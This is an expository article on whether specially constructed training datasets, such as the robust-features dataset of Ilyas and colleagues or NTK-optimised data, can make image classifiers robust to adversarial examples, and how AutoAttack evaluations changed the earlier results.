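# Can a training dataset alone make classifiers robust to adversarial examples?

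## What would it mean for a dataset to make a classifier robust?

An adversarial example is an input changed very slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research on the problem concerns image classifiers, which are now almost always neural networks and assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes such as "cat" or "ship". A network may classify 95% of new photographs correctly and still fail on nearly all of them once an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice. A robust classifier keeps giving the right answer under such changes.

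The usual way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network throughout its training and make it learn from the attacked images. This works to some extent, but it takes a lot of computing. Since 2019, a smaller line of research has tried to get the same result from the training data alone. Researchers alter the images once, in advance, then train any network on them in the ordinary way and test whether it is robust. The first such datasets looked successful until researchers tried a different kind of attack on the resulting networks, so we need to be exact from the start about what robustness is and how people measure it.

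### Threat models and budgets

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2021), the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, uses the most common one. The attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights ("white-box" access), and may add any perturbation δ of size at most ε to an image x. The attack succeeds if the network then gives its highest score to a class other than the true label y.

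The size of a perturbation δ depends on the norm used to measure it. CIFAR-10, the standard test bed, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one of those numbers. Its usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets every number change at once by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and its usual limit is 0.5, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. An attacker can concentrate that change on a few pixels or spread it across all of them, but spreading it evenly shifts each number by only about 2.3/255. A perturbation that changes every number by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit.

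Budgets also differ between datasets. Croce and colleagues use 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet, while papers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in nearly pure black and white, commonly use 0.3 of the full brightness range. A robust accuracy means very little unless the budget and attack are reported with it.

The budget is supposed to be small enough that the right answer stays the same. At 8/255 that is mostly true, but apparently not always. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues had three members of their team, plus GPT-4, classify the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network. They judged that 727 no longer recognisably showed the labelled object, and they estimated average human accuracy on the full attacked test set at about 90%. This is weak evidence for a human ceiling,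 because it relies on three raters from the research team and assumes that people would get every image right that the network got right. Still, 100% is probably the wrong target. Reaching the ceiling also would not make a classifier safe against everything, since robustness to small norm-bounded changes is, according to Croce and colleagues, necessary but not sufficient.

### Why a measured robustness is only an upper bound

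Researchers report two figures for a robust model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share it classifies correctly under *every* perturbation within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard (roughly, infeasible at scale as far as anyone knows), even for single-layer networks. So in practice, researchers run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly.

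That count can only err in one direction. If the attack finds an adversarial example, the image is certainly vulnerable. If it finds none, there may be none, or the attack may have searched badly. The reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack can only lower it. (Certification methods work from the other side and prove a lower bound, but often one far below the truth.)

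The gap can be very large. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined a defence that pairs each real class with a spare "dummy" class and counts a prediction of either as the real one. Standard attacks pushed images from the true class into its dummy class, which still counted as correct. The defence scored 58.61% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the field's standard suite. An attack that pushed images away from both classes at once reduced the same model's score to 29.52%.

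### The standard attacks

Most attacks exploit the same information that trains a network. Training computes the gradient of the loss L (a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse) with respect to the network's parameters θ, and moves θ so that the loss falls. An attacker computes the gradient with respect to the *image* and moves the pixels so that the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, does this in one step:

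$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Every pixel value moves by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. If the loss were a linear function of the image, this would be the best possible attack under an ℓ∞ budget, since each of the 3,072 numbers would add as much to the loss as it could. Real losses curve. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

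$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The symbol Π stands for projection. If a step moves a pixel outside the budget, the attack resets it to the nearest permitted value. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and an attacker can restart it from several such points.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how well PGD searches by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many different perturbations but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that a network able to withstand PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. The evidence came from ordinarily trained and adversarially trained networks. It gives no assurance about a model with gradient masking,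 where adversarial examples exist but the gradients fail to lead to them.

AutoAttack partly addresses that worry. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, built it from four attacks that need no manual tuning. APGD-CE is PGD with a step size that adjusts automatically, applied to the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. APGD-T uses the same search to push the image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn. Its loss is built from differences between the logits (the raw class scores) so that scaling the scores has no effect. FAB-T also targets the nine wrong classes in turn, but searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. Square changes the image by random search, using only the classifier's output scores and no gradients. An image counts as robust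 only if all four attacks fail on it.

### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote down the goal of a robust classifier as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the worst permitted change to a given image. The defender then chooses the parameters that make this worst case as mild as possible on average over images x and labels y, which is the outer minimization. Adversarial training approximates both by alternating between them. For each batch of training images, it runs PGD against the current network, then updates the parameters on the perturbed images instead of the originals. Each update changes the network, so the next batch needs new attacks.

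Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that generating those attacks with the customary ten PGD steps makes a training iteration take nine times as much compute as a normal one. Robustness also tends to lower accuracy on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at 8/255 with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture, and found that the robust ones scored 7.59 points lower on average.

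The improvement in robustness is still considerable. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in April 2026, a network with standard training has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. A model from the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues reaches 44.04% robust accuracy. The top entry, a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues, reaches 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Its training used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

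Two other models could be ranked first. RobustBench also lists a version of that top network with an extra operation, called MeanSparse, added after training. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel, who ranks by that score, names it the most robust model. But an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, cut its score to 73.10%, and the leaderboard ranks it second. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy for a transformer, based on their own AutoAttack run. The leaderboard does not list it. The state of the art is therefore 74% or perhaps 75%, and it has barely moved lately. The 98 robust models that Bunzel found in this category in mid-2026 all date from 2024 or earlier. More computing alone seems unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues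 extrapolate that current methods would need about 10³⁰ operations to match people, which would take 25,000 top-end processors some 3,000 years.

### Moving the optimisation into the data

Suppose now that the training procedure is off limits. Whoever uses the dataset will minimise the ordinary loss by gradient descent, with no attack in the loop, and the only thing left to choose is the training set D. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, state the resulting problem next to the one above:

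$$\min_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta;\, D),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here f( · ; D) is the classifier that standard training produces from D. The worst-case loss is the same as before, but the optimiser now adjusts the pixels of the training images, and sometimes their labels, instead of the network's weights. The classifier is still evaluated on ordinary test images, which only the attacker alters.

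A dataset D makes a classifier robust if a freshly initialised network, after standard training on D, has high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy under the strongest attack anyone can devise. Attacks may be used to make D, but not during training on it. On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy should be compared with 0% for standard training on the original images and about 74% for adversarial training.

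For a given architecture, searching over datasets cannot find a better solution than searching over weights, because any network trained on a dataset D is also one possible setting of the weights. Searching over datasets is also more awkward. Finding out how a changed pixel in one training image affects the final worst-case loss requires tracing its influence through an entire training run. Tsilivis and colleagues avoid this by using kernel regression, where a formula gives the trained model directly.

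A robust dataset would be useful because it has to be made only once, whereas adversarial training must be repeated for each new network. If a standard training run takes one unit of compute and an adversarial run takes nine, then training n networks takes 9n units with adversarial training, and n units plus the compute used to make the dataset without it. A dataset that took as much compute as 80 standard runs would break even at the tenth network, provided that the networks were equally robust. As Tsilivis and colleagues point out, datasets also fit different frameworks and codebases more easily than models do, and someone with a new architecture could use one without knowing anything about attacks.

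All this depends on transfer, meaning that data optimised for one kind of model also works for others. An adversarial image that fools one network often fools another, so Tsilivis and colleagues think it reasonable to hope that the optimised data will transfer too. If different networks share weaknesses, the cause may lie in the data they have in common. Their stated aim is to erase "non-robust features" from the data, which are patterns that predict the label but stop doing so after a permitted perturbation.

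### What counts as data alone

Datasets designed for robustness vary greatly in size. A full-size robust dataset has about as many images as the original and is meant to provide robustness with as little loss of clean accuracy as possible. Other work starts from dataset distillation, which synthesises a small training set to stand in for a large one. The size of a distilled set is given in images per class (IPC). CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a distilled version with an IPC of 10 replaces 50,000 images with 100. Training on so few images takes very little time but usually lowers clean accuracy, whether or not the set is designed for robustness. A robust distilled dataset must also make the classifier resistant to attack with the same few images, so it would be unfair to compare its scores with those of a full-size set without noting the difference in size.

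Much of the recent progress in adversarial training has also come from data, but all the networks described here trained on freshly computed attacks at every step, so none of them got its robustness from data alone. The leading networks learn from millions of extra pictures made by image generators. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one model entirely on synthetic images, and it reached 71.7% robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues varied the mix of original and synthetic images for a mid-sized transformer. Under a 40-step PGD attack, it kept 56.9% accuracy when trained on only the original CIFAR-10 images and 73.8% when nine-tenths of the images were synthetic.

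## Does removing non-robust features produce a robust dataset?

The best-known robust dataset came out of an argument about why adversarial examples exist. Earlier work mostly treated them as aberrations caused by the high dimension of images or by statistical flukes in the training set. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed instead that they arise because networks rely on non-robust features, which are genuine patterns in the data. Training purely for accuracy does not favor a cat's ears over a faint texture that people cannot see, provided that both predict "cat" equally well. If this is right, standard training on images stripped of non-robust features should produce a robust network.

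### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a single number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ \ge\ \rho$$

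A useful feature is also robust (formally, γ-robustly useful for some γ > 0) if the correlation survives the attacker:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of perturbations that the threat model permits, and the infimum selects the one that harms the feature most for each image. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with a ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. On average, it points towards the right label on unperturbed images and towards the wrong one after the attacker perturbs them. Since the definition includes Δ, a feature is robust only relative to a particular threat model. It may withstand small perturbations but fail under larger ones, or withstand changes to pixel values but fail when someone rotates the image.

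The classifier in this model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. Standard training increases the correlation between that total and the label, so it puts weight on any useful feature, robust or not. Adversarial training computes the total after the attack, when the non-robust features lower its correlation with the label.

### A toy case

Suppose each example consists of 101 numbers and the attacker may shift each by up to 0.4. The first number equals the label 90% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other 100 comes from a normal distribution with mean 0.2 times the label and variance 1.

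The first number alone classifies 90% of examples correctly, and the attacker cannot change that, since a shift of 0.4 turns 1 into 0.6 without changing its sign. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Each of the other numbers is weak on its own, but averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.1 while the mean stays at 0.2 times the label. The average therefore lies two standard deviations on the correct side of zero and classifies 97.7% of examples correctly. If the attacker shifts all 100 numbers by 0.4 against the label, the average lies two standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. Rescaled to variance 1, the average has a usefulness of 0.89 before the attack, which makes it the most useful feature here, but it is non-robust because its usefulness falls to −0.89 after the attack.

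Suppose we now train a classifier by setting the weight on each number to the average, over the training set, of the label times that number. This is the direction of the first gradient step in the model above, starting from zero weights. With plenty of data, the first number gets a weight of 0.8 and each weak one gets 0.2. The classifier scores 98.7% on clean examples and 3.6% under attack.

To remove the non-robust features, replace the 100 weak numbers in the training set with pure noise, unrelated to the label. The test examples stay as they were. With unlimited training data, the weights on the noise would be exactly zero, and the classifier would score 90% with or without an attack. With n training examples, though, each of those weights is an average of n random values and typically has a size of about 1/√n. The attacker can push all 100 noise inputs in whichever direction hurts, which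 lowers the correct side's total by about

$$0.4\times 100\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\ \approx\ \frac{32}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The first number, after its own shift, contributes only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to set against this.

| Training examples | Harm done through the noise weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | about 73% | under 1% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | about 89% | about 5% |
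| 10,000 | 0.32 | 90% | about 84% |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 90% |

With 100,000 examples, removing the non-robust features works perfectly. With 100, it lowers accuracy considerably and adds no robustness. The classifier is vulnerable because it has learned chance correlations between the noise and the label in a small sample, even though the two are unrelated in the distribution of the cleaned data.

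Real networks can also have weaknesses that do not come from the data distribution. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples for real networks that exploit aberrations in the classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and write that their findings do not rule out other causes of vulnerability. We cannot tell from the toy case whether the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 are "few" or "many" in this sense, because real images have far more features and deep networks learn by a more complicated rule.

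### Building the robust-features dataset

Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the non-robust ones by hand, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter them out. They reasoned that such a network relies mainly on robust features. They define the features a deep network uses as the activations in its penultimate layer, just before the layer that computes the class scores. Here, g(x) denotes those activations for an image x. They constructed the dataset as follows.

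1. Train a ResNet-50 (a common 50-layer image network) on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training image x, say of a cat, and draw another training image at random, ignoring the label of x. It might show a truck.
3. Change the pixels of the truck picture by gradient descent to minimise the distance ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂, where x_r is the picture as it changes. This takes 1,000 steps, each with an ℓ2 length of 0.1, and the only constraint is that pixel values stay between 0 and 1.
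4. Store the result under the label "cat", and do the same for every other training image.

Starting from a random image removes the unwanted features. The starting image has no connection with the label "cat", so any feature that the optimisation does not change will be uncorrelated with the new labels across the dataset, like the noise in the toy case. Ideally, every feature the robust network uses would stay as useful as it was, and every other feature would have zero correlation with the labels.

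The real procedure only approximates that. Gradient descent in step 3 can change other features too, though Ilyas and colleagues assume it does not. The adversarially trained network they use as a filter is also imperfect. Its accuracy falls from 90.83% to 70.90% under attacks within the perturbation budget it was trained for, so some of the features it passes on must be non-robust.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained fresh networks on the new images using standard training and attacked them with ℓ2 PGD on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the construction with an ordinary network as the filter.

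| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | PGD, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robust-features dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, robust-features dataset started from random noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Standard, control dataset from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

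The control shows that the optimisation itself does not create resistance to PGD, since only the images made with a robust network did so. Even so, training on those images never came close to matching adversarial training. At the usual budget of 0.5, it gave less than half the robust accuracy of adversarial training, and clean accuracy was also lower.

Part of the shortfall looks like the small-sample problem in the toy case. Under attack with a budget of 0.25, the trained network kept 77.33% accuracy on the robustified training images, 62.49% on robustified test images, and 48.27% on the ordinary test set. The last drop is presumably because the robustified images differ from real photographs.

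Ilyas and colleagues checked whether their attack was too weak. They ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps, tried many step sizes, and ran a different loss for 1,000 steps. Accuracy never fell by more than 2 points and levelled off at 48.27%. This was careful work by the standards of 2019, but all these attacks follow the gradient, so they could not rule out gradient masking.

### Training on mislabelled images

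In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to train networks on non-robust features alone. They took an image of class y, chose a target class t, and used PGD to find a perturbation, with ℓ2 norm at most 0.5, that made an ordinary network classify the image as t. They then labeled the perturbed image t. To a person, the images in the resulting training set look almost identical to the originals, and nearly all the labels look wrong.

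Networks trained on this set nevertheless did well on the original, correctly labelled test images. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, they reached 63.3% when the target class was random and 43.7% when it was the next class on the list. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad categories, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The version with the fixed shift is more convincing. With random targets, a little information from robust features might leak into the new labels and help. With a fixed shift, the visible content of every training image is paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned from that content would misclassify the test images. This happened when Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead. A network trained on the resulting images had a test accuracy of 5.8% and gave 65.5% of the test images the shifted label.

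They also trained five architectures on the images with shifted labels. When an architecture did better on the real test set, adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50 also fooled ordinary networks of that architecture more often. This fits the idea that attacks transfer because different networks learn similar non-robust features.

An objection comes from Wallace (2019), who trained a model on *unmodified* images that were all mislabelled in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. This model too generalised to the correctly labelled test set. Wallace therefore treats the experiment as one case of learning from errors, which makes the result less specific to adversarial perturbations than it first appears.

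The definitions pose another difficulty. Ilyas and colleagues concede that adding a useless non-robust feature to a useful robust one might produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust (Goh, 2019, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*). They answer that networks trained on perturbations of such features would not generalise, and theirs did. This seems right for the mislabelled images, but it does not rule out the same combination in a network trained on the robust-features dataset. The toy classifier with 100 training examples is such a combination.

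Attempts to repeat the mislabelling experiment have had mixed results. Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, could not reach the published accuracies even after searching over training settings. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports successfully replicating the experiment with both the random and the shifted labels.

### What AutoAttack did to the results

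The robust-features dataset did worse when Tsilivis and colleagues rebuilt it using a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, then trained four smaller networks on it. At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, a simple network with three convolutional layers scored 59.15% on clean images, 52.91% under 20-step PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack. AlexNet fell from 25.64% under PGD to 0.02% under AutoAttack, VGG11 from 34.64% to 0.40%, and ResNet20 from 7.35% to zero. The high PGD scores were largely due to gradient masking. With adversarial training, the same four architectures scored between 19% and 35% under AutoAttack.

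The dataset that Ilyas and colleagues released comes from a network trained against ℓ2 perturbations, so Tsilivis and colleagues tested that version separately. They used ℓ2 budgets of 64/255 and 128/255, which nearly equal the 0.25 and 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used.

| Network trained on the public dataset | Clean accuracy | PGD, 128/255 | AutoAttack, 128/255 | AutoAttack, 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
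| Simple CNN | 65.25% | 63.73% | 0.47% | 10.42% |
| AlexNet | 57.07% | 26.58% | 0.62% | 8.11% |
| VGG11 | 68.41% | 47.49% | 6.94% | 26.33% |
| ResNet20 | 72.36% | 35.71% | 0.19% | 7.21% |

The networks retain very little accuracy at the larger budget. At the smaller one, VGG11 still classifies about a quarter of the images correctly. It is hard to say how much of that accuracy comes from the dataset without a VGG11 trained on ordinary images and attacked in the same way. The nearest baseline is the ordinary ResNet-50 of Ilyas and colleagues, which has 4.49% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.25. Compared with that figure, VGG11 looks like a real improvement and the other three networks look only slightly better, but an architecture can differ from a ResNet-50 in robustness for reasons unrelated to its training data.

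Data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly flipping, cropping or recolouring images during training, also makes a large difference to robustness. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, noticed that Tsilivis and colleagues had not used it. They trained networks on an ℓ2 robust-features dataset with and without augmentation and attacked both with AutoAttack. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, robust accuracy was 8.24% without augmentation, 19.49% with flips and crops, and 20.76% with colour changes as well. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 4.27% to 12.76%. Clean accuracy rose much less, from 77.82% to 82.51%.

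Ilyas and colleagues used augmentation, and their 21.85% under PGD is very close to the 20.76% that Li and colleagues measured under AutoAttack, so the original ℓ2 figure seems about right for networks trained in roughly the original way. The near-total collapse that Tsilivis and colleagues found is probably partly due to their set-up. They trained for up to 2,000 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 50 for Li and colleagues, and chose the learning rates that gave the highest robust accuracy under gradient-based attacks. This may favour networks on which PGD fails because the gradients are uninformative.

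The robust dataset is still not an adequate defence. Accuracy of about 20% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is far below the 70.90% from adversarial training, and the 12.76% is for half the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. At the full budget, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports 2.0% for a network trained on the robust dataset and 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. That test used 100-step targeted PGD, which steers each image towards a particular wrong class, so the network failed even without AutoAttack.

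### Mixing robust and ordinary images

Mixing the robust dataset with ordinary photographs can improve robustness while keeping most of the clean accuracy. Wang and Horne drew a share of each training batch from the public robust-features dataset and raised that share from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. Robust accuracy rose with the share, and even 10% helped a great deal. With 90% robust images, clean accuracy was only about 4 points lower than with none. The pattern held for ResNet-50, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 under ℓ2 attacks. They tested ℓ∞ attacks only on ResNet-50, where the benefit disappeared at 8/255.

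Wang and Horne called this a "fairly effective defense mechanism", but they tested it only with PGD, using 100 steps for ℓ2 attacks and just seven for ℓ∞. Given the AutoAttack results on unmixed data, these gains need retesting before anyone relies on them.

They also tested an attacker who picks the worst of 775 combinations of small shifts and rotations of up to 30 degrees. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary images got 15.28% right, and one trained on the robust-features dataset got 9.88%. Lower clean accuracy explains only some of the gap. For rotations of at most 10 degrees, the ordinary network kept 85% of its clean accuracy and the other kept 80%. The definition of a robust feature allows for this, since training a filter against small pixel changes doesn't train it to select features that survive rotation.

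### Two claims with different fates

The claim that non-robust features exist in ordinary image datasets and predict the labels is easily confused with the claim that removing them from a dataset is enough to make standard training produce a robust network. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), published in the online journal *Distill* three months after the paper, listed the corresponding experiments separately and described the result on the robust dataset cautiously, saying that the trained models "seem to inherit non-trivial robustness".

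AutoAttack results do not affect the claim that non-robust features predict labels, because the evidence for that claim is accuracy on a normal test set, which involves no attack. Li and colleagues do narrow the claim, however. They trained encoders on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels: contrastive learning (matching altered copies of the same picture), masked image modelling (filling in hidden patches) and diffusion (removing added noise). They then fitted a linear classifier to what each encoder had learned and expressed its accuracy as a fraction of what the same method achieves on natural images. With contrastive learning, the fraction was 0.791 for robust images and 0.433 for non-robust ones. The lowest fraction for non-robust images across the three methods was 0.307.

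Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training and not "real" features. This goes a little far as a refutation of Ilyas and colleagues, who defined usefulness as correlation with the label. A method that never sees labels may well ignore a faint pattern that matters only for predicting them. But Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, and poorly between networks of the same architecture trained by different methods. This weakens the idea that networks share vulnerabilities simply because they share data.

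The later tests undermine the claim that removing non-robust features from the training data is enough to make a classifier robust. Ilyas and colleagues had written that if only robust features are useful, standard training "should result in a robust classifier". Standard training on their dataset produces a classifier with modest robustness at small ℓ2 budgets and almost none at the usual ℓ∞ budget. Self-supervised training did not help. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack at 4/255 to attack encoders trained on robust-features datasets. The weakest of the four training methods (the three above plus ordinary supervised training) scored 0.23% or 1.16%, depending on which network had served as the filter.

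The original authors answered their early critics in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) and said that the exchange had refined their understanding of adversarial examples. The replies appeared in August 2019, the year before AutoAttack, so they could not address the later results that most weakened their claims.

The tests don't show why the dataset falls short. The construction may not have removed the non-robust features properly, because the filter network is itself only partly robust and the optimisation disturbs features it should leave alone. Or the images may contain few enough non-robust features, but standard training still finds a fragile solution, as the toy classifier does with too few examples. The AutoAttack scores are consistent with either explanation. In both cases, part of the problem is that the construction matches the activations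 of one existing network without measuring how robust a new network trained on the images will be.

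## How does the neural tangent kernel allow a training set to be optimised?

One could optimise the training images directly for the robustness of the classifier trained on them, instead of copying the activations of an existing robust network. This is difficult because each pixel affects that robustness through an entire training run. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) replaces the training run with a formula that is much easier to differentiate.

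### Why differentiating through training is expensive

Standard training repeats the update θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ; D), where η is the learning rate and the gradient is taken with respect to the parameters. Suppose that one pixel p of one training image changes slightly. Every later gradient changes a little, and so do the parameters at which training computes the next one. If Jₜ is the derivative of the parameters at step t with respect to p, then

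$$J_{t+1} = (I-\eta H_t)\,J_t\;-\;\eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial p}\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t; D)$$

The last term is the pixel's direct effect on the current step, and the other term carries forward its effect on all earlier steps. Hₜ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, which has 10¹² entries for a network with a million parameters. Software can avoid writing out that matrix by working backwards from the final loss, but it then needs the network's intermediate state at every step. Storing the parameters alone for 10,000 steps would take about 40 gigabytes, and the whole calculation produces a single update to the dataset.

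The resulting gradients are also noisy and capture long-range effects poorly, according to a survey by Liu and Du (2025), *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation*. Many distillation methods avoid the problem by matching something simpler, such as the gradients that real and synthetic images produce at each step. Nguyen, Chen and Lee (2020), in *Dataset Meta-Learning from Kernel Ridge-Regression*, instead chose a type of model that needs no training run.

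### Kernel regression

A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input x from its similarity to each of the n training inputs, using a weighted sum:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,k(x,x_i)$$

The weights c must make f reproduce the training labels. If K is the n × n matrix of similarities between training inputs, this means that Kc = y, so c = K⁻¹y. The whole predictor is then

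$$f(x)=k(x,X)\,K^{-1}y$$

where k(x, X) is the row of similarities between x and the training inputs. For ten classes, each label becomes a list of ten numbers, and the predicted class is the one with the largest output.

A case with two training points shows how the data control the predictor. Let each input be a single number, let k(x, x′) = xx′ + 1, and place one training point at 1 with label 1 and another at −1 with label −1. Each point has similarity 2 to itself and 0 to the other, so the weights are ½ and −½:

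$$f(x)=\tfrac12(x+1)-\tfrac12(-x+1)=x$$

The sign of f gives the class, so the decision boundary lies at 0. Now move the point at 1 to 0.5 and keep its label. The similarity matrix and weights become

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1.25&0.5\\0.5&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad c=\begin{pmatrix}10/9\\-7/9\end{pmatrix}$$

and the predictor becomes f(x) = (4x + 1)/3. The prediction at 0.2 rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the decision boundary moves to −0.25.

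This also changes which inputs are robust. An attacker who can shift an input by 0.3 could push a test point at 0.2 across the old boundary but not across the new one. But the new predictor misclassifies a test point at −0.2 with label −1, which the old one got right. We can calculate both effects exactly without any training.

### From a network to a kernel

The connection to neural networks comes from asking how one training step changes a prediction. Suppose that a network f(x; θ) with a single output trains on the squared loss, ½Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², in very small steps. Each training example then moves the parameters along the gradient of its own output. By the chain rule, the prediction at any other input x changes over time as follows:

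$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\eta\sum_i \Theta(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big),\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)^{\top}\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

The neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′), is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output at x and x′ with respect to its parameters. It is large when changing the parameters to raise the output at x′ would also raise the output at x. Training on one image therefore strongly affects the predictions for other images when Θ between them is large.

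The kernel in the two-point case is a tangent kernel. The gradient of the model f(x) = wx + b with respect to w and b is (x, 1), and the inner product of the gradients at x and x′ is xx′ + 1. Gradient descent on the two points would end at the same line the formula gave.

In that linear model the gradients don't depend on w or b, so the kernel stays the same throughout training. In a real network they do, so the kernel changes as the network learns. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the kernel becomes constant during training as the number of units in every hidden layer goes to infinity, provided that the initial parameters are independent draws from a normal distribution and the network divides each layer's output by the square root of its width. Training must also follow the gradient continuously, which in practice means using a small learning rate.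 The kernel then depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the initial parameters, not on the particular draw or the training data. Each hidden unit changes by a vanishing amount, but there are so many units that together they can still fit the labels.

With a constant kernel, the equation for the predictions is linear and has an exact solution. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, write it as

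$$f_t(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta\,\Theta(X,X)\,t}\big)\,y$$

This is the average prediction over random initialisations. After long training the exponential term vanishes, leaving kernel regression with the NTK. A formula therefore gives the outcome of training an infinitely wide network.

The original proof covers fully connected networks, where every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the previous one. It also assumes a smooth activation function. The kernels used to optimise datasets mostly correspond to networks with ReLU activations, which are not smooth at zero, but Jacot and colleagues thought the smoothness assumption was probably unnecessary. Later work extended the theory to convolutional networks. The formula is only an approximation for finite networks, but in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues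 (2019) found excellent agreement between networks of practical size and their linearised versions.

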